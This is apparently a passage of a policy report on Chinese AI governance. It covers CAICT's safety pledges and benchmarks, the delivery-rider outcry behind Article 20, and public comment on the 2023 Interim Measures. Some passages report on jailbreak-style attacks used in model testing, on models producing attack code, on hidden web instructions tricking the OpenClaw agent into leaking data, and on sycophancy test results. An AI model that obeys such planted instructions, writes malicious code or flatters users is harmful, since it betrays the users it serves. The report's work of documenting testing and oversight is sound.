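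CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and evaluation datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT pointed to the risk policies of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including how they organise their safety teams and test their models. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed, according to CAICT's report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The 43 practices are self-reported, and CAICT describes testing to verify the disclosures as future work.

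Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) write in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although they call compliance patchy worldwide. They add that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader replied below the article that this "second round" was only a plan for future work, which companies had not yet been asked to sign, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments. The July text partly supports the reader, because it presents the commitments as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and the founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had lost interest.

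That second text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, added a seventh promise on international cooperation and asked companies to prevent the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". CAICT presented it as doing more about frontier risks. Yet it also dropped the passage on "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, which made it weaker on AI that its developers cannot control. CAICT's statement does not explain the deletion, which may have been only an editing decision.

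### CAICT's model tests

CAICT also tests models itself. It launched its AI Safety Benchmark through AIIA in April 2024 with more than 30 other organisations. The benchmark has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, such as prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. It originally covered three areas: legal and political "red lines", data security and social ethics. A second version in 2025 covers five: content, protection, applications, scenarios and frontier risks.

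The benchmark's first round, in 2024, included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. The May 2025 update reported only on hallucination, where a model states falsehoods as fact, and ChinAI concluded that the benchmark was shrinking. ChinAI later withdrew that judgement after finding a detailed set of tests on coding models.

Those tests, which CAICT ran in July 2025, are its most informative work on misuse. It assessed 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. For its code tests CAICT used fragments of real open-source projects and built more than 15,000 test items in nine programming languages, combining ordinary coding tasks with 13 methods of attack. It sorted the models into four levels of risk:

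| Risk level | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The worst results came from requests to write code from a text description. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of the more advanced prompt attacks. When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time. These results concern models from mid-2025, and the risk levels are CAICT's own, so "medium" may not match any level a foreign tester would use.

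CAICT anonymised most of its results. For example, it reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack. It did name DeepSeek's R1, which it tested with Ant Group, another signatory of the safety commitments. They found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of "content security" risk.

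CAICT acknowledges that Chinese tests focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign tests focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions. In its November 2025 report, it gave loss of control medium-to-low priority because it considered the danger very severe but unlikely in the near term. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, runs separate evaluations that are closer to British and American ones.

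In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests ranged from the safety of coding models to that of AI smartphones. On 5 November the business news site TMTPost (钛媒体) published the results of another test, which measured sycophancy, or a model's tendency to agree with users when it should not. According to *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026), the 26 models gave in to users 9.4% of the time on average, and the worst 25.5% of the time. The published summary does not name the models.

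### Have pledges and tests become requirements?

The recommendation pledge is the clearest case of a binding rule soon following a voluntary promise, though the pledge may not have caused the rule. No such rule has followed the 2024 commitments. The signatories promised red-teaming before every release, but they face no binding enforcement, and Zhang Linghan pointed out that Chinese rules still do not require regular red-teaming. Singer argues that MIIT's backing gives the promises particular weight, because industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities. This backing may make companies reluctant to ignore the promises openly, but it does not give regulators grounds to fine them.

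Some of the content is moving into more formal documents. CAICT has begun work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which covers how a company organises its staff, runs its processes and controls risks. The first of the 2024 commitments covers much the same subjects. CAICT's sycophancy test also referred to a 2026 framework for evaluating AI safety in the sectors that MIIT oversees. Companies have seats on many of the groups that write standards, so they can influence this step as well.

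MIIT is building a second benchmark. In July 2026 its National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, a separate institute from CAICT, began recruiting companies and experts to help. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre said existing frameworks did not meet the country's needs and industry required a standardised platform to support compliance. The new benchmark will cover 31 risks and score models on content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will combine automated stress tests with human oversight, and its targets include hallucinations, data leaks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The word "compliance" suggests that regulators may one day consider the results, but Chen does not mention any requirement to take the test.

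The centre complained about existing frameworks even though CAICT had spent more than two years on a benchmark under the same ministry. CAICT had made a similar complaint in January, writing that the industry had no authoritative, unified system of tests and that results from different institutions were hard to compare. A second benchmark could solve this problem if regulators adopt it. Otherwise it will add another set of results that companies cannot easily compare.

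Tests have more force when they measure compliance with a binding rule. In September 2026 a state testing centre in Shanghai opened a public platform for testing the safety of generative AI, which the city's economy and informatisation commission announced in *上海市信息安全测评认证中心发布全国首个生成式人工智能安全测试公共服务平台* (2026). One part of the platform checks whether text, images, audio and video carry the labels required by the 2025 measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025. Another detects face swaps and synthetic voices with reference to the deep synthesis rule. The platform is a service, aimed especially at small companies, but a company that fails the label check may be breaking the law, which is not true of one that scores poorly on sycophancy.

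### Who benefits

Companies get early warning of new rules, a chance to explain what is technically possible and a certificate to show customers. They also face little public embarrassment. CAICT gains a central position because it drafts the promises, collects the disclosures, tests the models and helps write the standards. MIIT, the industry ministry, also benefits. The CAC controls the algorithm registry, but safety testing gives MIIT its own role in overseeing the same companies.

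This closeness creates a conflict of interest. In its 2026 governance report, CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, for their guidance and support, and all three have signed the commitments that CAICT is supposed to follow up on. There is no evidence that CAICT has softened its findings for them. It rated 11 of the 15 coding models as medium or high risk, an unfavorable result for Alibaba, which made nine of them.

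The bigger weakness is that outsiders can do little with anonymous findings. A company choosing a coding model needs to know which two models CAICT considered high risk, and a researcher needs to know this too to check the result. CAICT can use anonymous scores to warn the industry about a general problem, and anonymity may make more companies willing to take part. But the scores put no commercial pressure on the developer of the worst model, and without a binding requirement, that developer can choose whether to fix the model.

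## Research that reached regulators through the press

Researchers who neither sit in a drafting group nor work in the industry can still influence a rule if their findings anger enough people. The best-documented Chinese case is Article 20 of the recommendation algorithm rules, which protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. The CAC wrote those rules mainly to control what people see online, so a clause on pay and rest looks out of place. The clause followed a magazine article about food-delivery riders that relied on several years of sociologists' work.

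### Fieldwork with riders

By 2020 about six million people delivered food in Chinese cities. The two main platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, together held almost 98% of the market, according to Sheehan and Du's *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022). The platforms' software assigned each order to a rider, usually in a batch of three to five, recommended a route and set the deadlines. A part-time rider who was even a minute late lost half the fee.

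Sun Ping, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, began studying riders and this software in 2017 and had contacted nearly a hundred riders by 2020. Many complained about the routes. One told her the software treated riders like helicopters, putting a trip at five kilometres when he had to ride seven. Sun called speeding and running red lights an "inverse algorithm", a way of working that riders had to adopt because of the software. She thought shrinking deadlines were the main cause of the rise in accidents.

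Zheng Guanghuai's team at Central China Normal University studied riders in Wuhan. They found that monthly earnings above 10,000 yuan, which had drawn many people to the job, depended on the platforms' early subsidies. Such pay became rare once the subsidies ended and more riders joined.

Sheehan notes that these scholars often cited American researchers, such as the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who treats algorithms as a form of culture. He describes no official response to the riders' problems until a magazine took up the research.

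### The magazine article

*Renwu* ("People"), a monthly that belongs to a state-owned publishing house, published its investigation on 8 September 2020 after six months of reporting. Chuang's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* (2020), an English translation by a left-wing collective that writes about China, shows how the journalists combined the sociologists' work with interviews. A former Meituan station manager recalled that the maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. One rider said he saw a bus kill another rider at a junction but did not stop because his own order was late.

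The article's evidence that shorter deadlines made riders' work more dangerous came mainly from the riders' own accounts and Sun's judgement. Its statistics were weaker evidence: police in Shanghai had counted roughly one rider casualty every two days in the first half of 2017, and police in Chengdu had counted 155 in 2018. These figures show that the work was dangerous, but they come from different cities and years and the number of riders was also growing, so they cannot show that shorter deadlines increased the danger.

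Some of the pressure on riders also came from managers. The station manager said that Meituan's software stopped sending orders to a rider who already had 12, but managers could add more by hand in bad weather, up to about 26. The headline nevertheless blamed "the system", which probably helped the article influence the CAC, because the agency regulates algorithms and has no responsibility for employment contracts.

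The article had more than three million views on the social network Weibo within a month. Bai Yansong, a leading television anchor, called on the platforms to treat workers as people rather than machines, and the state broadcaster's finance channel said the industry needed some oversight. Newspapers linked to different parts of the party-state disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted to change the algorithms, and others the contractual relationship between companies and riders.

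The companies responded within a day. Ele.me let customers offer to wait five more minutes, which critics dismissed as passing the problem to the customer. Meituan gave riders eight minutes of flexibility and promised to extend deadlines or stop taking orders in bad weather. Riders pointed out that Meituan had not fixed the unrealistic routes.

*Renwu* was also lucky with its timing. Sheehan and Du think the article might have been too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing the platforms. By late 2020 officials were turning against them, and regulators later fined Meituan about $530 million for antitrust violations. The two analysts doubt that any official commissioned the article, but it attacked companies that the government already wanted to restrain.

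### From outcry to Article 20

In November 2020 the CAC published a post urging technology companies not to make people "prisoners to algorithms". Chuang reads the phrase as an echo of *Renwu*, though the post was about consumers, not workers.

The following summer, on 7 July 2021, the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and determine pay. On 26 July seven agencies, including the competition authority and the CAC, issued guidance on riders' rights in the form of opinions, which rank below a departmental rule. According to Xinhua's *Chinese market regulator improves protection of food delivery workers* (2021), the agencies told platforms to pay at least the local minimum wage, relax delivery times and stop using the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders. They wanted a "moderate algorithm" (算法取中) instead.

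A month later the CAC published its draft rule on recommendation algorithms with a clause on workers. One passage in Sheehan's paper lists the clause among the changes between the draft and the final rule, but DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021) shows that it was already there, as Article 17:

| | Draft, August 2021 (Article 17) | Final rule, December 2021 (Article 20) |
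|---|---|---|
| Algorithms to improve | Those for assigning orders, pay, working time, rewards and penalties | The same |
| Workers' rights | A general duty to protect them | A duty to protect them, naming pay and rest |

The CAC therefore settled on the protection before it asked the public for comments. Later rounds can only have made the wording more specific.

This fits the account of the drafting advisers, who told Sheehan that the article and the outcry prompted the provision. He doesn't name them or say how many he spoke to. Their account is good evidence of why the subject came up, but weaker evidence of why the CAC's superiors and the other ministries accepted the clause. The campaign against the platforms may have mattered more in that decision.

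Article 20 is also weak. In DigiChina's translation of the final rule, it is not among the articles whose breach can lead to a fine. Regulators must deal with violations under whatever other laws and rules apply.

The clause also adopted little of the sociologists' diagnosis. *From Platform Economies to Platform Justice* (Sun, 2021), an essay published three months before the draft, argues that the whole business model needs rethinking because platforms put customers ahead of workers. Sun also warned against expecting technology to solve social problems, whereas the CAC asked the companies for better algorithms.

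### What changed for riders

The platforms responded to the rules. In July 2022 an engineering manager at one of them told Sheehan changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. In the public part of its filing with the algorithm registry, Meituan said its software calculated four possible delivery times and showed customers the longest. Ele.me said it would not use the minimum time and described how riders could ask for more in difficult conditions. These are the companies' own descriptions. Sheehan did not try to measure whether riders' lives had improved, but he cites anecdotal evidence that the work remained gruelling and precarious.

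Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) acknowledged in September that delivery countdowns could still push some riders to speed or run red lights. Since late July, apps in parts of Suzhou had paused the countdown while riders waited at traffic lights, and Meituan and two rivals had promised trials in Beijing. The CAC says platforms have also reduced or removed penalties for late deliveries, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). By then, Meituan had explained its algorithms to riders in 11 rounds of disclosure.

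Much of the recent pressure on platforms has come from bodies other than the CAC. Science and Technology Daily's *中央社会工作部：开展平台算法综合治理* (2026) reports that a party department and other agencies ran a campaign on the algorithms of eight major platforms in 2025 and extended it to 25 in 2026. In Shanghai, the market regulator pressed three delivery platforms in 2025 to revise their rules on safety, pay and hours. Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026) shows that the regulator judged those rules against a recommended national standard. The standard is formally voluntary, but it gave officials the detail that Article 20 lacks.

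The official trade union federation has also made platforms negotiate over their algorithms. The talks cover order allocation, pay and commission, hours and rest, time estimates and routes, and penalties, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國將推平台算法協商明確勞動者5方面權益* (2026). *Renwu* had raised most of these subjects six years earlier. Xinhua's *超2500万人受益！平台劳动规则变了* (2026) reported that 18 large platforms in delivery, ride-hailing and freight had signed agreements covering more than 25 million workers by 10 November 2026.

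In October 2026 the labour ministry published a draft of China's first departmental rules on gig workers' labour rights. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) says a person would have to review any decision to ban a worker's account, and companies would have 48 hours to answer complaints about pay, hours or bans. In CNA's *No easy gig* (2026), analysts said enforcement problems and financial pressures could limit the rules' effect.

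Most of this evidence comes from state media, officials and the companies, and it covers agreements and new features, not injuries. Without accident rates from before and after 2021, nobody can say how much safer riders are. But the authorities' many further measures suggest that Article 20 did not solve the problem.

### Why the CAC pays attention, and to whom

Sheehan considers the CAC especially responsive to public outcry because it monitors and censors online discussion. Its staff see anger building early, and calming it is part of their job. The hurried 2019 rule on online audio and video had followed a similar outcry, over the face-swapping app Zao. A commentary on the CAC's website praised the agency for meeting "the urgent demands of the broad masses".

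But censors can try to stop an outcry before it grows. In March 2020 *Renwu* published an interview with Ai Fen, a doctor who had shared early information about the coronavirus in Wuhan. Censors deleted it within hours, though readers kept it circulating by replacing words with emojis or reversing the word order. State media, by contrast, reprinted the article on delivery riders. Research is unlikely to change a rule through the press unless the authorities tolerate the story.

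Online opinion is also a poor sample of public opinion. Sun's team studied social media from 2009 to 2019 and found that 60% of the population produced 1% of online expression, while a small elite produced more than 70%. Food-delivery riders had been complaining and striking for years. China Labour Bulletin, a group that tracks labour disputes, recorded ten of their strikes in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019. Their complaints became a national issue only after a magazine with educated readers reported them.

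Scholars and journalists could describe the riders' problems in public, but riders who organised to demand a solution risked prison. In January 2021 an Ele.me rider set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and soon afterwards police arrested Chen, a prominent organiser. Chen ran 16 chat groups for 8,000 riders in Beijing, and prosecutors charged him with "picking quarrels", according to *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. Within months the government was adopting protections that riders had wanted. Sheehan and Du say the authorities have long arrested people who organise collective action while making policy to remove the cause of the anger.

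### Risks without visible victims

Most frontier risks lack several things that helped the delivery riders. *Renwu* could interview injured people, and its readers had ordered food and watched the countdown on their phones. The companies at fault were well known and already out of favour. A researcher who fears that a future model could help build a weapon or escape its developers' control has no victims for a journalist to interview, and the public may care little about a warning that depends on technical tests.

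The alarm over OpenClaw in early 2026 suggests that a risk can attract wide attention before it causes a disaster. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer with little supervision, spread rapidly in China. AI Safety in China describes a series of official warnings. On 5 February, MIIT's vulnerability database reported relatively high security risks in some versions. In mid-March, the national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick the agent into leaking data, and that it could misunderstand its user or install malicious plug-ins. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the agent's mascot.

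The manual's title drew more than a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning over 100,000 times. CNCERT then wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. AIIA began security tests focused on cloud providers, and TC260 drafted a practice guide.

This was almost the reverse of the riders' case. State security bodies raised the alarm and the public then took it up, so officials were not giving way to anger that outsiders had stirred up. Standards for agents were also already in preparation, and 13 Chinese companies signed safety commitments on agents in early February. AI Safety in China expects the episode to speed up this work considerably. The alarm may also have hastened the non-binding opinions on agents issued in May 2026.

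Independent researchers still contributed. A team from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in OpenClaw and supplied a patch, while Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a framework for securing the agent. For researchers who study severe risks, showing a dangerous flaw in a product that millions already use is probably the closest substitute for a victim's story. This works best for dangers that researchers can demonstrate in current products. The official warnings about OpenClaw covered leaks, misunderstandings, malicious software and misinformation, all of which users could already encounter, but did not mention an agent that deliberately evades human control.

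## Public comment periods

Anyone can send comments to the CAC when it publishes a draft rule, including researchers without an invitation to a drafting group, a well-placed employer or access to a magazine that would publish their views. But this stage comes late in the drafting, and the CAC does not publish the comments, so their effect is hard to trace. The best evidence that they matter is that the Interim Measures of 2023 became much less demanding between the draft and the final version.

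### What the law requires

The Legislation Law establishes the principle that people should "participate in legislation through various channels". Two sets of State Council procedures set out the details, one for the State Council's own regulations and one for departmental rules, including the CAC's. The legal scholar Jamie Horsley explains in *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) that the State Council revised both in late 2017. Since May 2018, the revised procedures have required public comment on most drafts.

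Article 15 of the State Council's procedures for departmental rules (规章制定程序条例) requires the drafting agency to publish its draft with an explanation and ask for comments, "generally" for at least 30 days. An agency may withhold a draft that the law requires it to keep secret. The article doesn't specify when an agency may allow less than 30 days. Foreign companies have long asked for 60 to 90 days because they have to translate each draft, then collect and translate their replies. The same article lets an agency include specialists in drafting a technical rule or delegate the drafting to them, which gives the CAC's expert drafting groups a legal basis.

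The procedures do not require an agency to publish the comments it receives or to answer them in public. Its drafters must summarize the opinions for the agency's legal office and explain how they dealt with them, but the agency does not have to publish the summary or the explanation. Horsley finds this particularly disappointing because an agency that has already written an explanation could publish one with little extra effort. In the United States, an agency must answer significant comments.

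If the drafters skip the public comment stage, the legal office can send the draft back. The office can also hold a second round of public comment. Commenters have fewer options if the agency ignores them. Chinese courts do not hear challenges to a rule itself, although anyone can ask the State Council to review a rule that conflicts with a higher law. Horsley thinks it is unclear whether a person could sue over a comment period that was too short.

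The State Council revised the parallel procedures for its own regulations in May 2026. Drafters must now seek the views of companies, industry associations and chambers of commerce as well as citizens, according to a justice ministry official quoted in the *People's Daily* (Zhang Cong, 2026). The new text also calls for faster work on urgent regulations that are narrow and uncontroversial. These changes don't apply to departmental rules, but they could matter for a national AI law because the procedures also cover draft laws prepared by State Council agencies (NPC Observer, *Unpacking Proposed Changes to the State Council’s Regulation-Making Procedures*, 2025).

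### How other agencies treat comments

Balla, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Notice the Comment?*, measured how Chinese authorities respond to public comments. In 2020 they searched the websites of 26 central ministries and 32 regional and city governments. Only 16 of the 58 published both the comments, at least in summary, and their own responses. Two of the 16 were central bodies, the Ministry of Transport and the People's Bank of China. The team did not search the CAC's website.

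The 16 authorities posted 1,233 consultations online, dating from 2004 to 2020, and published a response to 49% of them. For the rest, they did not even disclose how many comments they received. The share of consultations with a published response is probably lower across the whole government, since this sample includes only authorities that publish responses at least sometimes.

Most consultations attracted little interest. Where the authority reported the number of comments, more than half of the consultations received seven or fewer, including 96 that received none. Only four received more than a thousand.

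Officials agreed with all or most of the comments in 72% of the 382 responses in which they took a position. Agreement was less common among the comments that seven regional and city governments published individually, with a reply to each. Officials agreed with 40% of those on which they took a position, rejected 49% and partly accepted the other 11%. They gave a reason 85% of the time.

The two central bodies responded 42 days later on average than the regional governments. Their responses were 626 characters shorter, and they were less likely to agree with the public. The Ministry of Transport received 221 comments on a 2019 draft about river traffic. It said it planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, listed the main topics and thanked the public for its support.

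Balla and colleagues also found that officials responded more to longer comments and to critical ones. A detailed technical submission would stand out, because the average comment was 94 characters long and 92% of commenters mentioned neither professional expertise nor personal experience.

An official who agrees with a comment may still leave the rule unchanged, and the study warns that the responses could be just for show. It cites stronger evidence from a 2008 health reform, in which the state planning commission was more likely to change a provision when more commenters asked it to. However, this evidence comes from a single reform on which a great many people had an opinion.

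These findings suggest that comments on AI rules would have little effect. Steven Balla's earlier study of more than a hundred ministries and provincial governments, *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017), found that consultation was more developed below the central level and more common on subjects that were not geopolitically sensitive. AI rules come from a central agency and concern a technology in which China competes with the United States.

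### The CAC's record

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has asked for comments on drafts since at least 2016 and now does so for nearly every new regulatory document. People can email or mail comments to the responsible office or, for legislative documents, submit them through a justice ministry website, but they get no reply. The CAC usually holds one public round, and it also holds closed meetings with people it chooses.

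Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, compared the drafts and final versions of 25 documents that the CAC had drafted between 2014 and 2023. One of the study's two measures, Jaccard similarity, divides the number of different words that two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If a draft uses 400 different words, the final version uses 420, and 300 appear in both, the two texts use 520 different words in total and the score is 300/520, or about 0.58. Identical vocabularies score 1. The other measure, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears and is less affected by a text's length.

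Brussee tested four possible explanations for why some drafts changed more than others:

| Feature of the document | Did such drafts change more? |
|---|---|
| The CAC has weak preferences on the subject | Yes: median Jaccard score of 0.53, against 0.78 where its preferences are strong |
| More agencies issue the final version | Yes: correlation with similarity of −0.25 (Jaccard) or −0.38 (cosine) |
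| The subject is controversial in society | No clear difference |
| The technology or type of rule is new | No clear difference |

On this evidence, conditions inside the government matter more than pressure from outside. The CAC changed its drafts least on censorship, cybersecurity and its own powers, and more on personal data, data exports and AI.

The study is small, though, and some of its categories rest on judgement. Brussee rated the strength of the CAC's preferences by hand, and had to guess which subjects were controversial because the CAC never releases the comments. If the calculation used all 25 documents, neither correlation for the number of agencies is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The relationship looks much stronger without one outlier, a cybersecurity review rule that 13 agencies issued and barely changed.

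Word counts are also a crude guide to legal effect. Replacing "ensure" with "take effective measures to improve" barely changes the score but turns a guarantee into a duty to try. Like any comparison of a draft and a final rule, the scores also cannot show who asked for a change. Brussee acknowledges this and does not claim to have shown cause and effect.

Ignoring comments can cause problems for the CAC too. Its 2022 rules on data exports required security assessments that its local offices could not handle, and the offices approved only a handful of applications in the first year or two. In 2024 the agency reversed many of the requirements. Brussee suggests that the agency would have done better to take companies' concerns more seriously at the start.

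### The Interim Measures, from draft to final text

The CAC published its draft rule on generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after the release of ChatGPT. The draft made a chatbot's operator, much like a publisher, legally responsible for everything the system generated, whatever precautions the operator had taken. Brussee points out that this suits the technology badly, because whether an output counts as "fake" can depend on what the user does with it. For example, a picture of a dragon is accurate as an illustration of folklore but not of zoology.

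Few people expected the CAC to back down. None of the ten experts who discussed the draft in an online forum that April explicitly raised the possibility of a major rewrite.

Comments closed on 10 May. A CAC meeting approved a text on 23 May, and the final version, dated 10 July, appeared on 13 July with six more agencies as signatories. The public had the usual 30 days to comment, although Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes the comment period as fast-tracked. The CAC saved time after comments closed, publishing the final text 64 days later, one of the shortest gaps in Brussee's data.

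By Brussee's measures, the Interim Measures are the second most heavily amended document in the CAC's history. Several legal commentators compared the draft and final versions clause by clause, including Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, and Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. Sun and Zeng had earlier recorded public objections to the draft in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* (2023). The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* suggests where some of the changes came from. In the table, "no named advocate" means that none of these commentators links the change to a specific person or group.

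| Provision | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covers services to "the public", without defining the term | Exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China | Unnamed commenters, according to Duan and colleagues |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Industry representatives and lawyers, who doubted that a guarantee was feasible |
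| Outputs | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make them more accurate and reliable | Chinese experts who published critical articles and sent them to the CAC, according to Brussee |
| Retraining | Providers must stop a model from repeating prohibited content within three months | No deadline; retraining is one way to correct the problem | Probably industry, according to The China Project |
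| Real-name checks | Providers must verify users' identities | Requirement deleted | No named advocate |
| User profiling | Providers may not build profiles from what users type | Ban deleted; providers may not collect unnecessary personal information | No named advocate |
| Security assessment | Required of every service before launch | Required only of services able to influence public opinion or mobilise society | A group of seven Chinese scholars |

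The seven scholars have the strongest claim to influence. They proposed that the CAC apply the security assessment only to services that really could sway opinion or mobilise people, and the final text does so. The CAC had used almost the same phrase in its rules since 2018, which makes the match weaker evidence of influence, but the scholars had publicly asked for this change to a specific article before the CAC made it.

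Industry probably influenced the change on training data, since the final wording directly addresses the objection that companies and lawyers had raised.

When the CAC exempted research and internal use, it may mostly have been clarifying its draft rather than changing it. Sun and Zeng argue that the draft already applied only to services offered to the public, and that a widely circulated English translation got this wrong. Brussee, however, counts the exemption among the main concessions, and it did reassure companies that wanted to use chatbots in their own offices.

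Some deletions also had less effect than the table suggests. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, concluded on the day of publication that users could apparently use the services anonymously. Duan and colleagues were more cautious because other laws may still require identity checks. The final text did not say that a company must complete its security assessment before launch, but regulators soon turned the algorithm registry into a form of licensing. By early September 2023, eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" to open their services to the public.

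The CAC also dropped the draft's fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, leaving suspension of the service as the rule's own penalty.

Some changes made the rules stricter. The final text added health to the grounds on which companies must prevent discrimination. It also required them to report illegal content to the authorities and gave the CAC a way to have non-compliant foreign services blocked. It kept all the main political restrictions, including the duty to uphold "core socialist values".

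### Comments, ministries or the wish for growth?

Public comments were only one of the pressures on the CAC in those months. Six other agencies had to agree to the final text, and the government wanted a strong AI industry. Any of these could have produced a more lenient rule.

Some additions look more like the work of ministries than of commenters. New articles encouraged the development of chips and algorithms, the sharing of computing resources, and public collections of training data. These subjects are the responsibility of the planning commission and the ministries for science and industry, all of which signed the final version. Sun and Zeng think feedback from industry and lawyers may explain these articles too. Companies no doubt welcomed them, but the ministries had a more direct reason to want them.

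The signatures are harder to interpret. They follow the State Council's usual order for listing its ministries, though The China Project sees a sign of emphasis on innovation in the planning commission and the science ministry appearing above the ministries for industry and public security. Under Article 9 of the procedures, departments must jointly issue any rule that covers matters under more than one department's authority, and a rule that one department issues alone in such a case is void. So once the text dealt with computing power and public data, the CAC may have needed the other ministries' signatures whether or not they had argued with it.

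Commenters who wrote early probably had a much better chance of influencing the text than those who wrote on the last day. The CAC approved a text only 13 days after comments closed, so it probably began rewriting while comments were still arriving. One group of Chinese scholars had published five suggestions by 24 April, a month before the approval. The ministries may have continued to negotiate until July, since the procedures allow an agency's legal office to revise a text after the approval meeting. Nobody has published the version approved on 23 May, so it cannot be compared with the final text.

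China's top leaders wanted growth. Premier Li Qiang met the leading internet companies on 12 July 2023, the day before the rule appeared, and encouraged them. The meeting came too late to change a text dated 10 July, but it shows that the government was leaning towards growth. The final version also cited the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, which the draft had not. Angela Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the measures offer the Chinese public little protection and serve largely to help the industry develop.

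Growth explains why the CAC was willing to give way, but not why it changed some clauses and not others. It could have lightened the rule by cutting the labelling duties or the paperwork for training data, but instead it changed the requirements that engineers and lawyers had called impossible. Most likely, the government's priorities determined how much the CAC would concede, and outside critics showed it which requirements would do the most damage. If so, commenters influenced the clauses on training data and security assessments, and perhaps the one on outputs. The evidence is too weak to credit them with the removal of the real-name checks or the profiling ban.

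It is also unclear whether the critics succeeded through the public comment period. Sun and Zeng name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other companies, along with research institutes attached to MIIT, among those whose input seems to have influenced the rules. They infer this from public statements and changes in the text. But Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime were also helping CAICT write standards for generative AI that spring, so they had other ways to make their case. Academic critics may have had private access too. Zhang Linghan, for example, has spoken about how experts shaped the amendments and probably does not need to send comments to the public email address.

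While officials were drafting the e-commerce law, internet companies bypassed the regulators and sent reports directly to the leadership. They won its support, and the draft incorporated their existing practices. Brussee therefore warns against applying the findings on public comment to closed consultations, which may well have more effect.

### The AI companion rules

*Love, Simulated* (Roeingh, 2026) describes AI companions as chatbots designed for personalised and emotionally intense conversation. The CAC revised the rules on them between December 2025 and April 2026. Brussee's data end in 2023, so these rules are a new test of the pattern. The rules also concern children, who are unlikely to write to a regulator.

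The revision again eased the industry's duties, but this time regulators also strengthened the protection of minors. The draft would have allowed companies to offer children emotional companionship with a guardian's explicit consent. The final rules ban AI partners for minors, as Concordia AI reported.

Given the history of the Interim Measures, the easier duties for companies are expected. The ban is unexpected if the wish for growth drives every revision, because it closes part of the market. Brussee's findings are consistent with both changes, since several agencies signed the text and the CAC tends to revise its drafts more on consumer protection than on censorship. But the findings predict only how much a draft will change, not whether it will become stricter or looser.

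Parents or child-protection experts may have asked for the ban in their comments, another agency may have insisted on it, or the CAC may have changed its own mind. The CAC had already issued a rule specifically on children's personal data in 2019, so it would not have needed much persuading.

Critics could credibly argue that the guarantees of accuracy the CAC abandoned in 2023 were impossible to meet. Companies would struggle to make the same argument against the ban, because they can refuse to sell a virtual girlfriend to a 15-year-old if they can work out the customer's age. They could still complain to the CAC about the cost of checking ages and the loss of customers.

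## Technical standards committees

The Interim Measures require a security assessment for any chatbot that could sway public opinion, but they don't specify what a chatbot must do to pass. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, provides most of those criteria. Most of its AI standards are formally voluntary, but regulators use them to judge companies' filings, so a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public can hardly ignore them.

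### How TC260 makes a standard

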